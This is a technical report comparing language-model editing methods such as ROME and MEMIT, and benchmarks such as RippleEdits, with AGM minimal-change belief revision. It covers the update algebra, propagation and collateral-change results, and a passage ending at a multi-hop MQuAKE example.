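# Ripple effects and non-locality in model editing as evidence against minimal-change belief revision

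## What would minimal change and closure require of an edited model?

Model editing changes a trained language model's answer to one factual question without fully retraining the model. Engineers may want to update a model or correct a single mistake. Experimenters very often plant a falsehood to see how far it spreads. ROME and MEMIT, two much-studied methods, calculate a small change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Belief revision is an older subject in logic and philosophy that concerns how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it accepts something new, especially something that contradicts its existing beliefs.

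*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) notes that several early papers on editing aimed to keep a model logically consistent as it takes in new facts, and that editing therefore inherits the old problems of belief revision. It also inherits a standard from the dominant theory of belief revision, which holds that an agent's new beliefs should include everything that follows from them (closure under consequence) and should differ from the old ones no more than they must (minimal change). Edited models commonly fail to meet either requirement. They give the new answer but don't draw its consequences, and they change answers on which the new fact has no bearing. What these failures are evidence against depends on exactly what the standard requires and what the experimenters measure.

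### Belief sets and the AGM postulates

The dominant theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had been working on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on conditional sentences.

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences in a formal language. For any set of sentences A, Cn(A) is the set of all its logical consequences. Cn obeys three conditions: A is part of Cn(A), adding sentences to A never removes a consequence, and taking the consequences of Cn(A) adds nothing further. A belief set K is closed, meaning that it already contains all its consequences, so K = Cn(K). No actual person's beliefs are closed, since that would take a perfect logician. The philosopher Isaac Levi answered that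 K contains what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out. His answer has critics, but it makes sense of closure, because someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument and denies its conclusion violates her own commitments.

New information can enter K in two ways. Expansion adds the new sentence φ and closes the result under logical consequence, so K+φ = Cn(K ∪ {φ}). This works well unless φ contradicts K, in which case K+φ contains every sentence in the language, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. Revision, written K∗φ, adds φ and removes enough of the old beliefs to keep the result consistent. The standard method first withdraws ¬φ (the negation of φ) from K, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it, and then expands by φ.

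The hard part is deciding which old beliefs to withdraw. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts a textbook example. Someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, and infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then she learns that it is in Brazil. She could give up her belief about John's birthplace, Pedro's birthplace, or their being compatriots. Any of these would restore consistency, and logic does not determine which she should choose.

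The AGM postulates do not make that choice. They are eight conditions on the operation ∗, which Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, sets out in roughly the following form (⊆ means "is included in", ∧ means "and", ≡ means logical equivalence):

- (K∗1) K∗φ = Cn(K∗φ). The revised beliefs again contain everything that follows from them.
- (K∗2) φ ∈ K∗φ. The agent accepts the new sentence.
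- (K∗3) K∗φ ⊆ K+φ. The agent comes to believe nothing beyond her old beliefs, the new sentence and what follows from them together.
- (K∗4) If ¬φ ∉ K, then K+φ ⊆ K∗φ. If the new sentence does not contradict her old beliefs, she gives none of them up.
- (K∗5) If φ is consistent, so is K∗φ. Revision never lands the agent in contradiction unless the new sentence is itself contradictory.
- (K∗6) If φ ≡ ψ, then K∗φ = K∗ψ. The wording of the new information makes no difference, only its logical content.
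- (K∗7) K∗(φ∧ψ) ⊆ (K∗φ)+ψ. Revising by two sentences at once yields nothing that she would not get by revising by one and then adding the other.
- (K∗8) If ¬ψ ∉ K∗φ, then (K∗φ)+ψ ⊆ K∗(φ∧ψ). If the other sentence is compatible with the result of the first step, revising by both at once also loses nothing.

Minimal change and closure are norms. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, stresses that AGM describes rational revision, so a real agent who breaks a postulate has only revised her beliefs irrationally.

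The postulates also constrain revision less than they seem to when φ contradicts K, which is the case that matters most for editing. K+φ is then the whole language, so (K∗3) excludes nothing, and the condition in (K∗4) fails, so (K∗4) does not require any existing beliefs to be kept. Only (K∗7) and (K∗8) still express minimal change, and they just relate the result of one revision to the result of another.

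A theorem of Katsuno and Mendelzon makes the slack visible. Call a complete assignment of true or false to every atomic sentence a possible world. Write [φ] for the worlds in which φ is true and [K] for those in which all of K is true. For a language with finitely many atomic sentences, an operation ∗ satisfies all eight postulates if and only if each belief set K has a ranking of the possible worlds, ties allowed, such that

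[K∗φ] = min([φ], ≤K),

where ≤K is the ranking and, if K is consistent, its lowest-ranked worlds are exactly those in [K]. Lower means more plausible. To revise by φ, then, the agent goes to the most plausible worlds in which φ is true and believes whatever holds in all of them. Minimal change becomes closeness: she moves no further from her old picture of the world than φ forces her to.

The ranking comes from what Aravanis describes as extra-logical mechanisms, and Almeida and Casals count the lack of guidance on where to obtain it among the main obstacles to building working systems. If K contradicts φ, we can take any non-empty set of φ-worlds, rank it immediately after the worlds in [K], and rank everything else later. This is a legitimate ranking for K, and revision by φ then selects exactly that set. By the theorem, every consistent belief set that contains φ is therefore the outcome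 of some AGM revision of K by φ, however much else it changes. Full-meet revision is a familiar example, since it satisfies all eight postulates but has drawn criticism for implausible results. Ruling out gratuitous changes requires a sensible ranking or an added condition such as relevance, which protects beliefs about separate subject matter.

### An edit as seen from outside

Editing research usually writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, location, Paris). Hase and colleagues describe how an edit works in practice: the editor takes a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and changes the model's weights until the model gives the desired new answer instead of the old one. Everything else people want from the edit concerns how the model responds to other prompts.

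The most widely used tests come from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME. Its dataset, CounterFact, holds 21,919 records, each built around a false statement that contradicts what the model said before the edit. An edit passes the efficacy test if the model afterwards gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Two prompts per record test whether the model still gives the new answer when the wording changes. Ten more test locality, which the paper calls specificity, by naming neighbouring subjects that share the old object. For example, if the edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should still prefer Paris for the Louvre.

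None of these tests measures the consequences of an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, to do this. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Under logical generalization, the model must then also give Prince as Nicholas's sibling. Two compositionality tests combine the edit with other facts. For example, a question might be about the profession of Prince's sibling, or about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Subject aliasing repeats the sibling question using his full name, Prince Roger Nelson. The last two criteria cover facts that should not change. Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister (preservation), and his mother should stay the same (relation specificity).

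These tests clearly resemble the postulates. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) groups the postulates in a six-postulate restatement of AGM under success, consistency, minimal change and syntax independence. Success and consistency take priority over minimal change whenever they conflict with it. The restatement needs no closure postulate because a single sentence stands for everything it entails. With closure added back, the postulates and editing tests pair up as follows.

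| Requirement | AGM postulates | Nearest editing tests | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | K∗2 | Efficacy | The test compares two probabilities; AGM knows only acceptance |
| Syntax independence | K∗6 | Paraphrase, subject aliasing | The tests use rewordings and aliases, few of them strict logical equivalents |
| Closure | K∗1 | Logical generalization, both compositionality tests | The expected answer also depends on old facts that the model must keep |
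| Minimal change | K∗3, K∗4, K∗7, K∗8 | Neighbourhood prompts, preservation, relation specificity | The tests sample a few facts; the postulates govern the whole belief set |
| Consistency | K∗5 | No direct counterpart among the usual tests | CounterFact's "consistency" score compares the wording of generated text |

A test of closure assumes a view about minimal change, because what follows from an edit depends on which old beliefs are kept. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" entails that the tower is in Italy only if one also accepts that Rome is in Italy and that whatever is in a city is in that city's country. A revision that kept the tower in France by moving Rome to France would also satisfy closure. In RippleEdits, the view about which old beliefs should survive comes from the Wikidata knowledge base and handwritten logical rules for each relation. The benchmark tests only facts within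 two steps of the edit, because the full list of consequences could be enormous.

Testing for minimal change in AGM's sense requires comparing the edited model with the same model before the edit, but the neighbourhood score compares it with the truth. GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) scores 78.1 per cent on neighbourhood prompts before editing and 75.4 per cent after ROME edits. This small net drop is compatible with a larger number of answers having changed in both directions. The choice of facts to sample also matters. Meng and colleagues found that the locality test in an older benchmark, zsRE, was insensitive to damage because it draws its unrelated facts from a very large pool, while the damage is concentrated around neighbouring subjects. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) makes the related criticism that benchmarks such as RippleEdits use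 a predefined set of related facts, which captures local consistency but cannot reveal which facts elsewhere an update has corrupted.

### The Eiffel Tower is in Rome

Suppose an edit makes a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Some other answers should then change. The tower's country should become Italy, its visitors should fly to Rome, and a list of Rome's sights should include it. The answer to "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris?" should become no. A few answers should stay the same but for a new reason. For example, the tower's visitors still pay in euros, now because Italy, like France, uses the euro.

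Other answers should stay the same. The Louvre is still in Paris, Paris is the capital of France, Rome is in Italy and the Colosseum is in Rome. The tower is still made of iron and about 330 metres tall.

The edit leaves a third group of questions open, such as whether the tower was moved or was always in Rome, what stands on its old site by the Seine, and whether the world's fair of 1889, for which Gustave Eiffel's company built it, took place in Rome. The theory's distinction between revision and update applies here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "revision" for learning something new about an unchanged world and "update" for learning that the world has changed. Its example is a table on which there is either a book or a magazine, but not both. Someone who is told that there is a book on the table should conclude that there is no magazine, but someone who is told that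 a book has since been put there should conclude nothing about the magazine. Similarly, much of the tower's recorded history becomes doubtful if the editor means that it has always stood in Rome, but all of that history still holds if the editor means that somebody moved it last year.

A bare triple has no date or source, so it doesn't indicate whether an edit reflects a change in the world or corrects a model's mistake. RippleEdits includes recent changes as well as corrections, and applies the same criteria to both. Hase and colleagues list this missing context among twelve open problems with model editing. Another is that a new fact may fit many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, for example, both could be American or both Canadian. Stranger edits leave more facts undecided. If the moon were made of cheese, Hase and colleagues ask whether the Apollo missions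 brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome* tested ROME edits mostly on GPT-2, a small model by present standards. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model gave directions to the tower that went past the Colosseum, so the edit seemed to propagate. But the model completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with the Colosseum, as if it had not been edited, and it still named the Eiffel Tower when prompted for the famous tower in Paris. In one case it added that the tower was in Rome. The same pattern appeared in every example that reversed subject and object. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged in the ROME paper that an edit works in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

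By AGM's standards, the edit achieves success but fails nearly every other requirement. The model places the tower in Rome under one prompt and in Paris under another, and no consistent belief set could contain both claims. One person ran these trials, and some of the results change with the choice of prompt, according to the post. They still give a concrete example of what the more systematic tests are designed to detect.

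### Two meanings of "ripple effect"

Papers on editing use "ripple effect" in two senses that a belief revision theorist would want to distinguish. Cohen and colleagues, who introduced the term to the field, define the ripple effect of an edit δ as R(δ), the set of all triples the model must add, modify or delete to reflect the world after the edit. For example, R(δ) includes the triple that gives Italy as the tower's country. The set depends on the edit and the facts around it, and a poor editor makes too few of the changes in it.

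Within a year, "ripple effects" had also come to mean damage. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) focuses on unwanted side effects and attributes them to correlations in the model's internal representations. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) writes the edited model's knowledge as F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF), where F is the old knowledge, ΔF the intended edits and R(ΔF) the unintended changes. It cites Cohen and colleagues for the term, although they use R for the further changes that an edit requires.

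Some papers also use "ripple effect" neutrally or for both wanted and unwanted changes. In *RippleBench* (2025) it is a curve that gives the average change in a model's performance, wanted or not, at each semantic distance from the target. *ChainEdit* (2025) treats desired propagation and unintended side effects as two dimensions of one phenomenon. Some evidence supports measuring the two separately. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compared five editing methods and found that edits with many nearby facts to preserve tended to do more damage without a comparable gain in propagation, although this finding is correlational.

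To avoid confusion, this report uses "propagation" for the wanted spread of an edit to facts that follow from it, and "collateral change", or non-locality, for an unwanted change to answers that the edit has no bearing on. Too little propagation is a failure of closure, and collateral change is a failure of minimal change. An edit can fail in both ways at once. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model might also place the Louvre in Rome but still place the Eiffel Tower in France.

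### Three claims that the failures might support

Someone who cites these failures as evidence against minimal-change revision could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

The most modest claim is that current editors do not perform minimal-change revision. Test results bear directly on this claim, although the tests match the postulates only loosely. The results do not identify the cause of a failure. Hase and colleagues give three possible explanations for an edit that fails to generalise: the editing method may be at fault, the model may already have had limited ability to keep its beliefs consistent, or the model may be reproducing the views of the many authors in its training text and have no single set of beliefs to revise.

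A stronger claim is that no method of changing weights can amount to minimal-change revision. Establishing this would take an argument from how weights store facts, or a fair comparison in which the same model handles the same fact better when it receives it another way. A long list of failed editors would not be enough. Hase and colleagues observe that if a model can hold coherent beliefs at all, some setting of its weights should correspond to its having rationally accepted the new fact, which counts against the strictest form of the claim. But they doubt whether a small amount of training on a prompt and its new answer would ever find that setting.

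The most ambitious claim is that minimal change is the wrong standard. Editors' failures are weak evidence for this because, as Camargo argues, breaking a norm does not refute it. Stronger evidence would be cases in which following the standard leads an agent astray. Learning theory has a few such cases, though they don't involve editing. Aravanis cites work by Kelly showing that stricter forms of minimal change can substantially restrict what an agent is able to learn, even to the point of "inductive amnesia". One could also argue that the standard has no definite content for the model being edited. AGM needs a belief set and a ranking of worlds to define "as little as possible", but an editor starts with only the model's weights and its answers.

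## What do ROME and MEMIT change, and what do they try to keep fixed?

ROME and MEMIT edit a particular kind of weight matrix inside the model. They look for the change that produces the new answer while disturbing the matrix's other outputs as little as possible. Both methods therefore follow a principle of minimal change, but they apply it to vectors, without reference to sentences or what they imply, and use neither a belief set nor a ranking of possible worlds.

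Meng and colleagues designed ROME and MEMIT for transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, the hidden state, for each one. Each layer adds the outputs of two modules to that vector. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward module, or MLP, processes each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state of the last token.

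### Choosing a layer

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit. This experiment estimates how much each hidden state contributes to a correct answer by running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the experimenters record every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model loses information about the subject and will probably answer incorrectly. The third run repeats the second but restores one hidden state to its recorded value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the answer depends on information in that state.

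Across 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single hidden state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring only the feed-forward outputs at that token, over a run of ten layers, raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt. They put ROME's edit at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. The pattern holds on average but has exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, for example, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric".

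However, causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and edited each at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful on facts that tracing placed there (correlation −0.13). Average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last.

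So a successful edit at some layer is not evidence that the model stored the old fact there, because the edit may override whatever the other layers contribute. This weakens the account of storage that motivated ROME, but it doesn't affect the algebra, which applies to any linear map. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the algebra to a language model that isn't a transformer. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, skips the tracing and uses a software library's default layer.

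### The feed-forward module as a memory

A feed-forward module has two weight matrices. In GPT-2 XL, the first expands a token's vector from 1,600 numbers to 6,400, a nonlinear function adjusts the result, and the second reduces it to 1,600 again. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that each intermediate unit works like an entry in a memory. The unit would respond to a particular pattern in the text, its key, and contribute a fixed vector, its value, that favours the words likely to come next. Interpretability researchers still use this model, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

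ROME uses a different version of it. Call the second matrix W. The key k is the whole list of 6,400 activations that enter W, and the value is the vector Wk that comes out. A key is therefore spread over many units, and many keys share the same weights. The idea that a linear map can serve as a memory goes back to papers by Kohonen and Anderson in 1972. If the columns of K are the stored keys and the columns of V are their values, the best memory is the matrix W that minimises the total squared error:

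‖WK − V‖² = Σ ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖².

Meng and colleagues assume that training has left W at this minimum. The list of keys and values isn't available, but the edit needs only C = KKᵀ, the uncentred covariance of the keys up to a scaling factor. They estimated C from 100,000 keys collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model. The sample includes every kind of token, so C reflects punctuation and common words as well as the names of things the model stores facts about.

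### ROME's edit

To edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME first computes a key for the tower, written k∗. It runs the model on several short random texts that each end in "Eiffel Tower" and averages the activations entering W at the last token. This computation doesn't use the relation being edited, so a question about the tower's height will produce nearly the same key as a question about its location.

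ROME then uses gradient descent to find the new value, v∗, a vector that would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" if W returned it at that token. No weights change during the search. The search minimises the average of −log P("Rome") over versions of the prompt with different random openings, plus a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a". Meng and colleagues added the penalty to prevent "essence drift", in which the model starts treating the subject as a different kind of thing. The penalty is the main protection for the tower's other properties, since the model recalls all of them through the same key, but it doesn't always work. After an edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

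ROME then writes the pair into the matrix. It looks for a new matrix Ŵ that solves

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗.

The new pair must hold exactly, and the error on the stored pairs should be as small as that allows. The solution takes a few lines. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives ŴC − VKᵀ = Λk∗ᵀ. The original matrix was already optimal, so WC = VKᵀ, and subtracting leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ and choosing Λ to satisfy the constraint gives

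Ŵ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗) k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The added term is a column vector times a row vector. This product is a rank-one matrix, which gives ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) its name. The edit takes about two seconds for GPT-2 XL on one GPU.

Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, reformulate the problem as minimising ‖ŴK − WK‖², the total squared change in what the matrix returns for the stored keys. This gives the same update without assuming that W was an optimal memory. ROME's update gives the matrix that changes the outputs for the stored keys least among all those that return v∗ for k∗.

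### What happens to every other key

The formula also gives the effect on any other key k, such as the Louvre's. Multiplying both sides by k gives

Ŵk − Wk = (v∗ − Wk∗) × (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗).

The bracket on the left is the change the edit makes to the tower's value. The fraction is a single number that measures how much the two keys overlap. The value for every other key therefore changes by a multiple of the tower's change, with a size and sign that depend on the key.

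Suppose keys had just two components and C were the identity matrix. Let the tower's key be k∗ = (1, 0) and the Louvre's be k = (0.6, 0.8). Then k∗ᵀk = 0.6 and k∗ᵀk∗ = 1, so the Louvre's value changes by 60 per cent as much as the tower's. If the edit shifts the tower's value by (2, −1), it shifts the Louvre's by (1.2, −0.6). The value for a key at right angles to the tower's, such as (0, 1), does not change.

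In a real model C is not the identity, and this redistributes the damage. Suppose C has ones on its diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, so the two components of a stored key tend to be large together. The Louvre's share falls to 12 per cent, because its key points in a direction that many stored keys share. But the key (0, 1) now receives −60 per cent, a shift in the opposite direction. The squared change summed over the stored keys is 36 per cent smaller than with the simpler update, which ignores C. Because ROME minimises this total, it can change a particular unrelated fact more than the simpler update would.

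A model's keys could all have zero overlap with one another only if it had few enough facts. A space of 6,400 dimensions has room for at most 6,400 such keys, and CounterFact alone covers 20,391 subjects. ROME also faces a stricter limit because it needs the inverse of C, which exists only if the stored keys span all 6,400 dimensions, as Gupta and colleagues point out. A key that had zero overlap with all of those stored keys would have to be zero itself, so every ROME edit that changes the matrix also changes the matrix's output for at least one stored key.

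The overlaps might still be tiny, since a space this large has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. Networks seem to use them to represent more things than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) extends the formula to a long series of edits and finds that the interference would vanish if the representations were perfectly perpendicular. Otherwise it accumulates, and enough of it makes the model forget.

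Later layers can also absorb or amplify a shift in one matrix's output, so the shift alone doesn't determine whether the model's answer changes. There is some evidence that overlap matters for answers too. For ROME and MEMIT edits on three models, *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* reports rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9 between the similarity of two facts' hidden states and how much editing one fact disturbs predictions about the other. This fits the formula but doesn't test it directly, because the similarity measure uses hidden states instead of keys and leaves out C.

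### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands at once. It drops the exact constraint and adds the errors on the new pairs to the errors on the old ones:

minimise Σ ‖Ŵkᵢ − vᵢ‖² (old pairs) + Σ ‖Ŵkⱼ − vⱼ‖² (new pairs).

Write K₁ for the matrix of new keys and R for the gaps between the values wanted for them and the values that W now returns. The best change to W is then

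Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a number λ that sets how heavily the old pairs count. A typical λ is 15,000.

With a single new fact, the fraction of the intended change that another key receives becomes k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k / (1 + k∗ᵀC₀⁻¹k∗). In the two-component example with C₀ as the identity, the Louvre's key now receives 30 per cent of the intended change instead of 60, but the tower's own key receives only half of it. The interference is smaller because the whole edit is smaller. This partial edit departs from AGM, in which the agent accepts the new sentence whatever other beliefs she has to give up.

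MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between that state and the current one, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8. MEMIT reruns the model after each step because changing one layer alters the keys in the layers above it.

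The number of layers edited is a separate choice from whether the new pairs must hold exactly or approximately. Gupta and colleagues used both methods, with a more stable implementation of ROME, to edit 1,000 CounterFact facts one at a time in a single layer. The neighbourhood scores were almost identical, at 75.3 for ROME and 75.2 for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and 81.9 and 82.1 on GPT-J. They also extended ROME's exact constraint to batches of up to 10,000 edits, with results close to MEMIT's. In practice, it seems to matter little whether the new pairs hold exactly or approximately. Extra layers help mainly with large batches. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, spreading the edits over several layers gave better results only for batches of more than about 1,000.

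### The original scores and how they have aged

ROME and MEMIT owe their reputation to results on CounterFact. The table gives percentages from the two original papers. GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters.

| Method and model | Number of edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 78.1, 75.4 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 83.0, 78.9 |
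| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 in sequence | 50.2 | 50.4 | 83.5, 50.2 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 in one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 83.5, 73.7 |
| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX | 10,000 in one batch | 97.2 | 82.2 | 81.6, 70.8 |

These results were striking in 2022 because ROME seemed to change one fact and leave its neighbours mostly alone. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single fact also reached 100 per cent efficacy on GPT-J, but its neighbourhood score was 10.3 because the model gave the new answer for nearly every related subject. After 10,000 edits in sequence, however, ROME's scores were at about chance level, which is 50 per cent because each test only compares the probabilities of two answers. MEMIT did far better, though it lost about ten points of locality on each model.

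Later work is more critical of even the single-edit scores. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the usual evaluation with one designed to resemble real use. On the QAEdit dataset, ROME's and MEMIT's success scores for single edits fell from 0.85–0.99 to 0.55–0.69 across three models. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) goes further and calls the field's success illusory.

Repeated editing is the other main worry. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that after 25 sequential edits, on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, ROME had lost both its earlier edits and its locality entirely, while MEMIT kept perfect scores on GPT-J at every recorded checkpoint. An earlier draft blamed weight editing in general, but the published version withdraws that claim. However, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that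 MEMIT's neighbourhood score declined continuously in a longer run on GPT-J, with edits drawn from a set of 2,000. ROME's sudden collapse may also be partly due to its implementation, because the stabilised version used by Gupta and colleagues avoids it.

*Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) describes both ROME and MEMIT as popular, and researchers in 2026 still use them as standard baselines. In a fairly typical recent assessment, *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that MEMIT's edits barely affect GPT-2 XL's general ability to predict text (perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises from 17.80 to 17.90) but still shift the model's output distribution away from the original.

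### A minimality criterion without logic

ROME's optimisation problem looks a lot like revision in AGM. The constraint Ŵk∗ = v∗ corresponds to success, and the distance ‖ŴK − WK‖² corresponds to the ranking, because it picks out the nearest acceptable outcome. Nothing in the problem corresponds to closure. The distance depends on which keys appear in Wikipedia text and how often, and the search for v∗ raises the probability of the word "Rome". No term requires the model to place the tower in Italy, or to update any other fact that would have to change if the tower were in Rome.

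The criterion works against propagating some consequences of an edit. A list of Rome's sights should now include the Eiffel Tower, and the natural way to add it would be to change the value that W returns for Rome's key. But under the criterion, any change at that key is an error, just as it is at the Louvre's. This explains why edits work in only one direction, because when subject and object are swapped, the model looks up a key that the criterion protects.

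An edit is more likely to update consequences that concern the edited subject, because the model looks them up with the edited key. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to place Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings included Loch Lomond. The new value evidently carried enough information about Scotland for later layers to use, although the search for that value had only optimized for naming the country.

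MEMIT applies one logical test before it calculates anything. It rejects a batch in which two edits give different objects for the same subject and relation, such as baseball and soccer for the sport Michael Jordan plays. A batch that put the Eiffel Tower in the city of Rome and in the country of France would pass, because city and country are different relations.

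## Do edits carry through to their consequences?

Neither ROME nor MEMIT calculates what follows from an edit, so only experiments can show how far an edit propagates. In most experiments, an edited model usually gives the new answer to a direct question but gets most of the consequences wrong. The size of the failure varies a great deal with the kind of consequence, and part of the failure existed before the edit.

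### Facts within two steps of the edit

RippleEdits covers the widest range of consequences. Cohen and colleagues based its edits on 2,000 recently added Wikidata facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. (Their abstract gives 5,000 edits, but these groups add up to 4,000.) They used the recent facts unchanged. In the other two groups, they replaced each fact's object with another of the same type, so an edit might make London the capital of France. Each edit comes with 19 to 27 test questions on average, spread over six criteria.

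The table illustrates the criteria with the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and gives GPT-2 XL's average scores in per cent. MEND is an editing method that trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more local change.

| Criterion | Example of a correct answer after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | The tower is in Italy | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
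| Compositionality I | The mayor of the tower's city is the mayor of Rome | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Compositionality II | The building that houses the restaurant Le Jules Verne (the tower) is in Rome | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Subject aliasing | "La tour Eiffel" is in Rome | over 86 | over 86 | over 86 |
| Preservation | After an edit that adds a designer, Stephen Sauvestre is still a designer too | – | – | – |
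| Relation specificity | The tower is about 330 metres tall | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Cohen and colleagues give no overall average for preservation, which they test with only about one question for every two edits. Low scores on relation specificity indicate that edits changed facts they should have left alone, not that they failed to carry through to their consequences.

Cohen and colleagues excluded every edit that did not take hold and every test question that depended on facts the model did not know before the edit, so neither problem explains these scores. The edited models still failed most of the remaining questions, except those about aliases. Given ROME's algebra, one would expect higher scores on compositionality I, where the question names the tower and so retrieves the edited key, than on compositionality II, where it does not. ROME's scores on the two were almost identical.

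Edits carried through less well when the subject was famous. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8 per cent for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for famous ones, perhaps because a famous subject has more related facts that need to change. Among models with 345 million to 20 billion parameters, larger ones did better on average.

Cohen and colleagues classified 200 cases on each of three models in which a ROME edit failed to carry through to a related fact. The model repeated its old answer in only 20.5 to 27 per cent of these cases. In the rest, it gave a non-answer such as "unknown", or something wrong or irrelevant. The edits evidently affected many related facts without correcting them.

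Cohen and colleagues also tried a baseline that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". Averaged over the three groups, this in-context editing beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. GPT-3, which they could test only in this way, averaged 82.8 per cent on recent facts, 90.3 on random ones and 77.7 on popular ones, but it passed only 31 per cent of the logical generalization tests for popular subjects. In a sample of 100 logical generalization questions, it declined to answer 49 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for LLaMA.

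### Chains of facts the model already knew

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) focuses on questions that combine several facts. Suppose an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as Britain's prime minister. To say who is married to the prime minister, the model has to combine the edited fact with a second one, about Sunak's wife. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and MQuAKE's questions have two to four hops.

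One of the harder cases contains two edits, which make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. Before the edits, the answer was Emeryville, the home of Pixar. Afterwards it should be Beijing, because the university employed Watt.

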